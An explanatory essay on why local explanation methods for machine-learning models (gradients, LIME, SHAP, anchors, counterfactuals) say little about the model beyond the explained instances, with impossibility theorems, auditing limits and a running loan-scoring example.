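# Why local explanations do not describe a model far from the explained instances, and what this does to user trust

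## What a local explanation says about a model

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for one input, such as why it refused a loan or labelled a photograph a wolf. Interest in these explanations grew as models became more complex. People can understand a short formula by reading it, but not a neural network with millions of parameters. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a complex model needs a second, simpler model to explain it. Local methods build that simpler model for one input at a time, in the hope that a function too complex to describe as a whole is still simple near that input.

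People tend to judge a whole model from explanations of individual predictions. A loan officer who has read a dozen explanations, for example, forms an opinion of the whole system and relies on it accordingly. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), an overview of methods that let people correct models through explanations, notes that local explanations, by construction, fail to capture how the model behaves far from the explained cases. This makes it harder for people to correct the model and to decide where to trust it. How serious the problem is depends first on what each kind of explanation describes, and for which inputs.

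### A model as a function

A model here is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$. The input, called an instance, is a list of feature values, such as an applicant's age and income, the pixels of an image, or the words of a review. The output is usually a score or a probability, which some rule then turns into a decision.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by age $a$ alone:

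$$f(a)=\begin{cases}a-20 & \text{for } 20\le a\le 45\\ 70-a & \text{for } 45\le a\le 70\end{cases}$$

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 15 points, which means applicants aged 35 to 55. A 30-year-old scores 10, so the lender refuses her. If she asks why, an analyst can truthfully say that each year of age adds one point and she is five points short. This explanation can be written as $g(a)=a-20$, which matches the model exactly from age 20 to 45. At 65, the formula predicts 45 points, but the model gives 5.

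The formula overstates the score above age 45 but still implies the correct decision up to 55, so someone who compared only approvals and refusals would find no error between those ages. Fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's outputs, can only be calculated for a specified set of inputs. Measured on decisions, the formula's fidelity is 100 percent for applicants aged 20 to 55 and 70 percent for applicants spread evenly from 20 to 70.

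### The main methods and the inputs they cover

The gradient is an early method of local explanation and still the simplest. For each feature, it gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined explanations as gradients of a class probability at single data points. In the loan model the gradient is +1 at age 30 and −1 at age 60. Strictly, the gradient describes the model only at the instance and for vanishingly small steps away from it. How much further it remains accurate depends on the shape of $f$, which the gradient alone does not reveal. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a linear model, which the output and gradient at a single point determine completely, with a model that is linear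 on the large scale but has tiny, steep ripples. In the rippled model the gradient reflects only the ripple where the instance lies. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the vanishingly small step with a neighbourhood, the region around the instance in which the method fits its explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, using nothing but the classifier's outputs. The method first rewrites the instance in parts that a person can recognise, for example the presence or absence of each word in a document or of each patch in an image. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random, runs the model on every copy, and weights each copy by its closeness to the original. Then it fits a surrogate,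 a simple model that imitates the complex one, to the weighted results. Out of a class $G$ of simple models it picks

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity; in the usual linear version it amounts to a cap on the number of features in the explanation. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate fits the model near the instance:

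$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the same copy expressed in terms of recognisable parts, $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The weights never reach zero, so the neighbourhood has no boundary.

The choice of $\sigma$ can change the explanation. Suppose the same weighted fit is applied directly to age in the loan model. With a small $\sigma$ around age 30, the fitted line rises by about one point a year. With a $\sigma$ so large that all ages from 20 to 70 count about equally, the rising and falling sides cancel and the line is flat, as if age made no difference. Both lines are solutions to the same problem for the same applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin suggested estimating how well the line fits the altered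 copies and showing the user that estimate. This would show that the flat line fits poorly, but a user given the rising line, which fits well, would not learn that it stops holding at 45.

Gradients and LIME both produce feature attributions, explanations that give each feature a number for its part in the output. So does SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, but its numbers answer another question: how did the output for this instance come to differ from the model's average output? Begin with no information about the applicant and predict the average. Reveal her features one at a time and note how far the expected output moves at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all orders, a rule from cooperative game theory. For feature $i$ out of a set $F$ of $M$ features,

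$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The numbers add up exactly to $f(x)-E[f(X)]$, the distance between this output and the average one. In practice, as Günther and colleagues note, software mostly computes $v(S)$ by keeping the known features fixed and averaging over the others as they occur in the population, without regard to whether the combination is one that a real applicant could have.

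A SHAP value therefore describes the instance and a background population together. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) put SHAP in a separate family from the gradient and LIME because it depends on a baseline of other inputs that may lie far from the instance. They put Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the instance, in the same family as SHAP. In the loan model, where age is the only feature, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score. With applicants spread evenly from 20 to 70, the average is 12.5, so the 30-year-old's age has a SHAP value of −2.5. The 60-year-old's value is also −2.5, although one more year would raise the 30-year-old's score and lower the 60-year-old's. If the other applicants were all spread evenly between 35 and 55, the average would be 20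 and the 30-year-old's value would be −10, with no change in the model. It is a mistake to read the value as a forecast of what happens when the feature changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove general theorems to that effect.

None of these attributions tells its reader where it stops applying. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, the same three researchers who had written the LIME paper, criticised linear explanations on exactly this ground, LIME's included, and proposed if-then rules in their place. An anchor is a rule $A$ that the instance satisfies and that nearly guarantees the model's output, whatever the remaining features are. They attach two quantities to it:

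$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=E_{D(z|A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=E_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule for which the model gives the same output as for the explained instance. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. The search accepts rules whose precision very probably reaches a threshold, 0.95 in the paper, and selects the one with the largest coverage. For a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would go bad, one anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or lower, which was enough for the prediction "bad loan". A reader can see that this rule gives no information about the model's prediction for an applicant with a score of 700.

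In the age model, "under 35, therefore refused" is an anchor for the 30-year-old, with a precision of 100 percent and, if ages are evenly spread, a coverage of 30 percent. But an anchor's boundary need not be exact. A rule that ran to 35 years and nine months would still clear the 0.95 threshold and would cover slightly more people, so the search would choose it if it could, even though the lender approves everyone in those last nine months. Precision and coverage also depend on $D$, the distribution from which the method draws its test inputs. For tables of data, Ribeiro and colleagues drew on a validation set. For images, they kept the anchored patches and covered the rest with another picture, a result they call quite unrealistic, so a precision of 95 percent on these pictures does not imply 95 percent on photographs.

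A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They define such an explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed constant. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible and so describes what they call the "closest possible world", though they think several counterfactuals will often serve a person better than the single closest one. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change, without needing to understand the model's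 internals.

Such an explanation concerns only two inputs, the actual one and the altered one. It does not show what the model would do with an income of £60,000. Günther and colleagues point out that we can infer a little more if the altered input is the nearest one with a different outcome, which they call a strong counterfactual, because every closer input must then have the original outcome. For the 30-year-old, the nearest approved age is 35, so the lender must refuse everyone between 25 and 35. Practical algorithms, however, search locally and return a nearby input with a different outcome, which may not be the nearest. If the search returned 50, the applicant would know that the lender approves 50-year-olds but would know nothing about ages between 30 and 50.

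Teso and colleagues also count example attributions as local explanations. These attributions identify the training cases that contributed most to an output, such as an earlier approved application that resembles the current one.

Anchors already apply beyond a single instance. A set-level explanation is meant to hold for a set of inputs that it specifies. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over its whole input distribution, often through a surrogate that imitates the model everywhere, as in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020).

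### Extrapolation error and the coverage gap

The officer who takes "each year adds one point" and expects a 65-year-old to pass easily makes an extrapolation error by applying a local explanation to an input outside its neighbourhood. The explanation was correct for a 30-year-old. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the same error can arise with a neural network that judged the sentiment of reviews. In a sentence containing "not bad", LIME correctly gave "not" a positive influence. A reader who applies that explanation to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to have a positive influence there too. Ribeiro and colleagues add that even where the model is roughly linear nearby, people may misjudge which inputs count as near.

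The coverage gap is the model behaviour that none of the explained instances shows. Suppose the officer works at a branch near a university and every explanation she reads concerns an applicant under 45. Each one correctly shows that one more year of age adds one point to the score. Even if she never applies an explanation beyond the age at which it holds, she cannot learn that the score falls after 45, because nobody has shown her a case in which it does. Teso and colleagues warn that individually faithful explanations can leave people with an incomplete and deceptively optimistic picture if they miss part of the model's behaviour. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020) treats this as a problem for training models through explanations and calls it narrative bias, meaning that the model looks better on the instances it explains than it is overall.

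The two failures need different repairs. Stating the range over which an explanation is valid prevents extrapolation error but doesn't narrow the coverage gap. Explaining more varied instances does narrow the gap, but people can still apply an explanation outside its range. Suppose the officer now sees one applicant aged 30 and one aged 60, and learns that the score rises with age at one point and falls at the other. If she extends both trends as straight lines until they meet at 45, she may be wrong about the ages in between. A model that followed the same lines but capped every score at 12 would produce identical scores and gradients at 30 and 60, and it would approve nobody.

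### Trust in a prediction and trust in a model

The 2016 LIME paper by Ribeiro and colleagues distinguishes trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once in use. A local explanation bears directly on trust in the prediction. For example, a doctor who sees that a model based a flu diagnosis on sneezing and headache can compare that with what she knows about flu and the patient. But Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that explaining a single prediction "is not sufficient to evaluate and assess trust in the model as a whole", and they proposed explaining several well-chosen instances instead.

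Either kind of trust should be calibrated, meaning high where the model is reliable and low where it isn't. Trust allocation is the practical task of deciding which outputs or kinds of input to rely on and which to check. Suppose 65-year-olds repay as well as 45-year-olds, so that refusing them is a mistake. An officer with calibrated trust would accept the model's scores for younger applicants and send the older ones to a colleague for review. The officer at the university branch can't do this, because she trusts the model as much for 65-year-olds as for 30-year-olds and nothing in her explanations would lower that trust.

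The problem is worse when one person supervises many decisions. People have time for only a few explanations, so Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's method includes a budget for the number a person is willing to look at. A supervisor who reads ten explanations from a system that has made a million decisions has direct evidence about only those ten, and she infers whatever she believes about the other 999,990. If the model goes wrong in a particular way on 1 percent of cases, or ten thousand decisions, the chance that a random sample of ten includes none of them is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 percent. Even if the fault affected a fifth of all decisions, roughly one such sample in nine would miss it. Her ten cases are probably less representative than a random sample, since the cases that reach a supervisor are often from her own branch or ones somebody complained about. She may also see a faulty case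 without noticing the fault, because "each year takes off one point" looks wrong only to someone who already knows that older applicants repay.

A single local explanation can show that a model has a fault, but a small number of sensible explanations cannot show that it has none. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one post showed the classifier relying on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation did not show how widespread the fault was, so they checked the training data, where "Posting" appears in 22 percent of the examples and 99 percent of those belong to the atheism class.

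So the supervisor can't infer how the model treats unseen cases from the ones she has seen without a premise that the explanations don't supply. She might know that the model is linear, in which case one gradient and one output determine its output everywhere. Or she might know how someone chose the ten cases, which would let her do the sort of arithmetic above, but only for faults she would recognise. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could supply the premise by disclosing how simple or robust the model is, or by vouching for an explanation throughout a region around the instance.

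## Proofs about what can be inferred from local explanations

Several theorems show that a local explanation implies little about other inputs unless its reader already knows something about the model. Their proofs change the model where the reader has not looked, while keeping everything she has seen, including the explanation, the same. If the class of possible models allows such changes, the explanation cannot rule them out.

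### Reading an attribution as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat a person with a feature attribution as someone running a statistical test. She wants to know how the output depends on feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of the instance $x$, and she is choosing between two answers, for instance that the score rises with age near 30 or that it falls. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the set of models for which "rises" is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the set for which "falls" is true. Her test is a rule $h$ that turns the attribution $\Phi(f,x)$ into a probability of rejecting "rises". Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

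$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f,x))\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1}h(\Phi(f,x))$$

Specificity is the probability that she keeps "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when it is false. The symbol inf means the lowest value over the set, so each number describes the model on which her rule does worst. If she ignores the attribution and rejects "rises" with a fixed probability $\tau$, her specificity is $1-\tau$ and her sensitivity is $\tau$, which add up to 1. An attribution helps her only if some rule for reading it raises the sum above 1.

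Under fairly weak conditions, no such rule exists for SHAP or Integrated Gradients. The proof relies on two properties of both methods, which their users often count as merits. A method is complete if its numbers always add up to $f(x)-E[f(X)]$, as SHAP values do. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the number the method would give it if its own function were the whole model.

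There are also two assumptions. The baseline must include some values of feature $j$ outside the interval from $x_j-\delta$ to $x_j+\delta$; if the baseline is the training data, a single training case out there will do. And the model class must contain models that behave in either of the two candidate ways inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks built from rectified linear units, a very common design, compute piecewise linear functions and can reproduce these shapes exactly. Under both assumptions, every complete and linear method and every rule $h$ satisfy

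$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

so no way of reading SHAP values is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

The age model is enough to show why. There the 30-year-old, with 10 points against an average of 12.5, has a SHAP value of −2.5 for her age although her score is rising. Now consider a rival lender with the model

$$r(a)=\begin{cases}40-a & \text{for } 20\le a\le 40\\ b\,(a-40) & \text{for } 40\le a\le 70\end{cases}$$

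The rival also gives a 30-year-old 10 points, but its score falls by a point a year at that age. We can still choose the slope $b$ above age 40. The rival's average score is $4+9b$, so the SHAP value at 30 is $10-(4+9b)=6-9b$. With $b=17/18$, the score climbs from 0 at age 40 to 28⅓ at age 70, the average is 12.5, and the SHAP value is −2.5. Both lenders therefore give the applicant the same score and the same attribution. Under the rival's model, however, she was closer to approval last year than she is today. The original lender will approve her at 35, while the rival will refuse her until she is nearly 56.

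The general proof works in the same way. It fixes the model's behaviour inside the interval, attaches a straight line outside it, and tilts the line until the average output takes the required value. By completeness, that average determines the attribution, and by linearity, the construction can be done one feature at a time. So for any behaviour near the instance and any number $\phi$, there is a model with that behaviour and that attribution. In particular, $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_1$ each contain a model with attribution $\phi$. The rule returns the same probability $h(\phi)$ for both models, so specificity is at most $1-h(\phi)$, sensitivity is at most $h(\phi)$, and their sum cannot exceed 1.

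Tilting the line also changes the attributions without changing the model's local behaviour. In the rival's model, the 30-year-old's age has a SHAP value of +6 when $b=0$ and zero when $b=2/3$, but the score near age 30 is the same in both cases and falls by one point per year. A feature's SHAP value can therefore be positive when raising the feature lowers the output, or zero when changing the feature still affects the output.

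The problem remains even with a guarantee against sudden jumps. Neither lender's score changes by more than one point per year, so both would satisfy a rule against steeper changes. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds for Lipschitz models, which have a cap on steepness.

### Zero values in a clinical-trial study

Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the danger with a study of cancer trials. Ruishan Liu and colleagues built Trial Pathfinder, a tool that uses health records to simulate how a trial would have turned out under different eligibility criteria. The outcome is the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death in the treated group with that in the control group. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes the tool's Shapley value for a criterion as the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion, taken over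 all combinations of the others. Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival".

A Shapley value is an average, so it can be zero when a criterion's effects cancel. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither of two criteria in force, 0.75 with either one alone, and 0.80 with both. Adding a criterion first lowers the ratio by 0.05 and adding it second raises it by 0.05, so each has a Shapley value of zero. Yet dropping either one from the full trial changes the ratio from 0.80 to 0.75, so a Shapley value of zero doesn't imply that dropping the criterion would have no effect. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns features that vary continuously or at least take more than a few values, and a criterion is either in force or not.

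None of this shows that the trial study gave bad advice, because Liu and colleagues also tested relaxed criteria directly by simulating trials that used them. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05, while *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* reports that the hazard ratio rose by 0.05. Whichever is right, the simulations don't depend on what a Shapley value means.

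Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend direct testing in general. A person who can query the two lenders' models needs only the scores at 29 and 31 to tell them apart. But Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. If someone knows an upper limit on a model's steepness and wants to find out whether a 5 percent change in the values of ten pixels can move its output by more than 1 percent, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would let her catch more than 90 percent of such cases with no false alarms.

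### Very small changes

SHAP remains unreliable even when the question concerns only tiny changes to the instance, because the average it calculates still depends on people far away. Bilodeau and colleagues compare methods on the task of distinguishing models whose output moves by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ when the feature changes by up to $\delta$ from models whose output moves by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. For a small enough $\delta$, a rule that uses the gradient gets this right every time. Rules that use SHAP or Integrated Gradients do no better than guessing, however small $\delta$ becomes.

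The proof guarantees the gradient's success only for changes that are "small enough", and how small depends on the particular model. Someone who sees only the gradient doesn't know that distance. The lender's gradient is +1 at both age 30 and age 44, but it holds for the next fifteen years at 30 and for only one year at 44. A single safe distance for a whole class of models requires a limit on how quickly their gradients can change.

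*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves that eight methods, including LIME, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and a standard way of computing SHAP values, all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. This is compatible with the contrast between SHAP and the gradient, because SHAP makes altered copies of an applicant by filling in missing feature values from other people in the baseline, so its "neighbourhood" can reach across the whole population.

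To show that misleading pairs of models need not be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also worked out an average over a very simple family, $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with $n\ge 2$, where $a$ follows a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$ the gradient is $na-1$. Let $m=E[X^n]$ lie between ½ and 1, and let the baseline have a mean of zero, which they assume without stating it. Any complete method then gives the feature the value $a(1-m)-1$. The gradient is positive and the attribution negative whenever $a$ lies between $1/n$ and $1/(1-m)$, which always includes the range from ½ to 2. A person who reads the direction of the effect from the sign of the attribution is therefore wrong for at least 28.6 percent of these models. With $a=1$, $n=2$ and $m=0.6$, for example, the gradient is 1 but the attribution is −0.6.

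Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, found that local Shapley values and LIME do not reliably detect locally important features, even when the explanations are computed exactly and the features are independent.

### Which models an explanation rules out

The hypothesis test requires a particular question, such as whether the score rises with age. Günther and colleagues drop that requirement and study whether an explanation carries any usable information about the model at all. The reader begins with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models she considers possible. Seeing the output for the instance $x_0$ eliminates the models that give a different output there. Seeing the explanation then eliminates any remaining models that would have received a different explanation. An explanation is non-trivial if it eliminates at least one model that the output did not.

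Decision trees with at most three successive splits have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero at an instance therefore rules out only the trees with a boundary running exactly through that instance. The remaining trees can still do practically anything that trees of this depth can do.

Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it reduces the Rademacher complexity of the models that remain. This is a standard measure from learning theory:

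$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\frac{s_1 f(x_1)+s_2 f(x_2)+\dots+s_n f(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

To measure how flexible a class of models is, we draw $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ at random and toss a coin for each, setting $s_i=+1$ for heads and $s_i=-1$ for tails. We then find the model in the class whose outputs agree best with the tosses, and average that agreement over many repetitions. If the class contains a matching model for each possible pattern of tosses, then knowing that the true model belongs to the class implies nothing about the true model's outputs on those inputs. Randomly drawn inputs practically never coincide with the explained instance, so an informative explanation has to restrict the model's possible outputs on other inputs.

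Faithfulness isn't enough to meet this standard. An "explanation" that merely repeats the output is perfectly faithful to the model, and it eliminates nothing.

The main results for the common methods are as follows.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a cap on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
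| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a cap on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100 percent | a decision tree of any depth | a cap on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a cap on the tree's depth, or a cap on steepness together with the score at the counterfactual |

To prove this for the gradient, we can take a differentiable function that matches the coin tosses and bend it in a tiny region around the instance until it has the required gradient there. The region can be small enough to exclude all $n$ random inputs, so the function still matches the tosses. A counterfactual that need not be the nearest one adds only one input to fit, which is possible for any class that can fit every finite set of inputs.

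Although SHAP averages over the whole population, the SHAP values at an instance depend only on the overall average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the instance. A deep enough tree can put each random input in a region so small that it contains no such inputs and hardly affects the average. The tree's output in that region can then change with almost no effect on the SHAP values. The result holds even for additive models, where each feature contributes separately and its SHAP value is exactly that contribution minus its average. SHAP is supposed to work best for these models, and the age model is one of them. The value of −2.5 is correct, but if the applicant knows only that the lender uses some decision tree, possibly a very deep one, it gives her no usable information about how the lender scores a 65-year-old.

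Anchors with less than 100 percent precision fail for a related reason. A rule with 95 percent precision allows exceptions but does not limit where they lie, so a deep tree can place them at any finite list of inputs that satisfy the rule. An anchor with exactly 100 percent precision is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, provided that it covers a positive share of inputs, because every input that satisfies it must have the stated outcome. The nearest counterfactual is informative for a similar reason, though practical algorithms rarely guarantee either perfect precision or the nearest counterfactual.

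Günther and colleagues add that their negative results extend to any number of explanations. If each explanation is uninformative, so is the collection. The supervisor with ten explanations still has ten outputs, which are themselves evidence if she has grounds for treating them as a sample. For a class as rich as those in the table, the explanations add no further evidence about other cases.

### How far a promise of smoothness reaches

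A developer can supply the missing premise by guaranteeing that the model is smooth. A cap on the gradient alone is too weak, as Günther and colleagues point out, because the gradient could still change direction arbitrarily fast. With a single feature, capping how fast the gradient changes means capping the curvature. If the curvature never exceeds $\kappa$, then a straight-line forecast from $x$ to $x+t$ has a limited error:

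$$\bigl|f(x+t)-f(x)-f'(x)\,t\bigr|\le\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa t^2$$

Suppose a lender tells a 30-year-old that her score is 10, that it is rising by one point a year, and that the curvature is nowhere above 0.01 points per year squared. She can forecast a score of 20 at age 40, with an error of at most 0.5, and a score of 45 at age 65, with an error of at most 6.1. Since the lender approves anyone with at least 15 points, she can be certain of approval at both ages.

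The lender with the age model could not truthfully make this promise, because its model's slope jumps from +1 to −1 at age 45. Suppose it rounded off the peak so that the slope changed steadily between ages 40 and 50. The curvature there would be 0.2, and the lender would have to use that figure as its cap. The forecast for age 35 would then be 15 points with a possible error of 2.5, so the applicant could not tell whether she would be approved even five years ahead. At 65 the possible error would be more than 120 points. Yet the gradient would still count as informative under Günther and colleagues' definition, as it does for every finite cap. They acknowledge that the definition establishes whether an explanation carries information but not how much, and they leave open which caps are tight enough to be useful.

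A developer can also make a narrower, more precise claim by stating how far an explanation holds. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one that comes with a radius and a limit on how much the explanation changes within that radius. They prove that, for the class of differentiable models with a cap on their gradient, the gradient is informative with such an attestation but not without it. For example, the lender can truthfully attest that the slope is one point per year for everyone within ten years of age 30, which fixes the score at every age from 20 to 40. The attestation implies nothing about a 65-year-old, and its stated range makes this clear.

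### Checking explanations without access to the model

Both promises come from the developer, who may have reasons to mislead. In a blog post about a 2023 talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg, Jessica Hullman reports a distinction between cooperative settings, where everyone wants an accurate explanation, and adversarial ones. A company that has refused a loan gains little by revealing the real reason, since the applicant could then make the smallest change that reverses the decision. The company also has a lot of freedom in how it explains the refusal, because different explanation methods give very different accounts of the same output. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make the same case on legal, philosophical and technical grounds in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*.

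The recipients might try to check the explanations themselves. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor, or a group of users who pool their letters, with access to three things: a random sample of cases, the model's decisions on them, and the explanations that came with those decisions. They represent each explanation as a region $R_x$ around the instance together with a simple classifier $g_x$ that should match the model there. The local loss of an explanation is the share of inputs in its region on which the two disagree:

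$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\,\big|\,x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$ for an acceptable local loss and tries to estimate the share of explanations that do worse.

A case can test an explanation only if it falls inside the region where that explanation applies. Suppose 1,000 applicants pool their letters. If age is the only feature and an explanation applies from ages 20 to 45, the region contains about half the population, so some 500 applicants can test it. If there are instead 20 independent features and the region spans half the range of each, it contains less than one person in a million, and the 1,000 applicants almost certainly include nobody who can test the explanation.

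The auditor might hope to combine many weak tests of different explanations, even if no single explanation gets enough of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg rule this out in general by constructing families of models for which a handful of cases in each region gives the auditor no information at all. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region, and let $\epsilon$ be the larger of two tolerances for error in the auditor's estimate. For every auditing procedure there are then a model and a set of explanations on which the auditor goes wrong with a probability of at least one third, if the number of cases is no more than

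$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances this is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. The explanations in the proof are as simple as explanations can be: a box with a single predicted outcome inside it. There is also a matching positive result. An auditor who splits the cases in two, and uses one half to test the explanations of the other, succeeds with a number of cases that likewise grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

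Whether an audit is feasible therefore depends on how small the regions are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which they have to be tiny. The inputs lie on three nested spheres with nearly equal radii, and the model assigns the inner and outer spheres to one class and the middle sphere to the other. For any instance on the outer sphere and any linear explanation meant to hold in a ball around it, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In 10 dimensions that is one input in about 20,000, and in 20 dimensions one in more than a billion. An accurate explanation in this example therefore covers so few inputs that hardly any can be used to check it.

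They believe explanations of images are just as local, but they infer this from how the explanations look and don't measure it. For tables with few features, they are more optimistic about anchors, which aim for the largest possible coverage. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, because it is unclear what region a SHAP value describes. An explanation that passes the audit may still not be trustworthy, because it can match the model locally and mislead in other ways.

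The result depends heavily on the auditor's lack of access. If she could query the model on inputs she chose, she could generate cases inside a region instead of waiting for them to fall there. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, implies that about 740 random inputs from a region are enough to estimate one explanation's local loss to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the number of features. She would still need to produce realistic inputs inside the region, which is easier for age and income than for photographs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor would need more access to the model to audit the explanations, and they leave the question of how much to later work.

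Günther and colleagues extend the argument to European law, citing Article 86 of the EU's AI Act as an example of a legal right to an explanation for people affected by automated decisions. They argue that the recipient of a local explanation can deduce nothing tangible from it unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. Legislators surely did not have such uninformative explanations in mind, they say, and they find it hard to imagine that current local methods could be appropriate under the Act. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg add that a legally required explanation is useless if nobody can verify it.

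This is an argument about what the law ought to accept, and Günther and colleagues note that the interpretation of such rights is still disputed. The argument is strongest if the right to an explanation includes a right to learn something about how the model treats cases other than the applicant's own. If the right covers only the reasons for a single refusal, "you are five points short, and each year adds one" might satisfy it, even though this explanation implies nothing about a 65-year-old. The applicant still could not tell whether the lender had made the explanation up.

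### Worst cases and trained models

One objection to all these theorems is that they concern whole classes of models, while a lender uses a single trained model. Training on real data doesn't produce arbitrary functions, and it has no tendency to select the rival with the same SHAP value as the original lender's model. A decision tree with a tiny region for each awkward input belongs to the class of all decision trees, but few people will deploy one.

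Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not exclude the possibility that structure from the training data or the learning algorithm makes attributions more useful in practice, which is why they also ran experiments on trained networks. Their average over the family $ax^n-x$ partly addresses this possibility by showing that errors can be common as well as possible, but they draw $a$ from a normal distribution, which is not how models are trained.

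In the framework of Günther and colleagues, the objection is that $\mathcal{F}$, the class of models that training produces, is much smaller than the class of all differentiable functions or all trees. This may be right. They mention that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so smoothness and good performance are compatible. But knowing that trained models are generally fairly smooth isn't enough for a reader who wants to predict a score at 35. She needs a figure for the curvature, and the rounded age model shows that even an ordinary function can have one too large to help her. Jessica Hullman's account of von Luxburg's talk describes the resulting dilemma, in which researchers can prove that explanation methods work well for simple models, which hardly need explaining, but can guarantee little of use for deep networks with many features.

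The talk also covered n-Shapley values, an attempt to solve this problem with more detailed attributions that add terms for combinations of up to $n$ features. They recover the model's structure faithfully once $n$ reaches the size of the largest group of interacting features. If 20 features all interact, the explanation needs more than a million terms, so it is no easier to understand than the model.

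Another objection is that a local explanation is only meant to account for one decision, so it shouldn't be faulted for implying nothing about others. Günther and colleagues reply that every practical method computes its explanation by probing the model at other inputs, either nearby or across the population, and that there is no formal way to judge such a method if each explanation stands alone. This is a reasonable case for their framework, but it doesn't show that the explanation is useless to an applicant who only wants to know about her own refusal. The objection is weaker for the loan officer or the supervisor, who use explanations of some cases to decide how far to trust the model on the rest.

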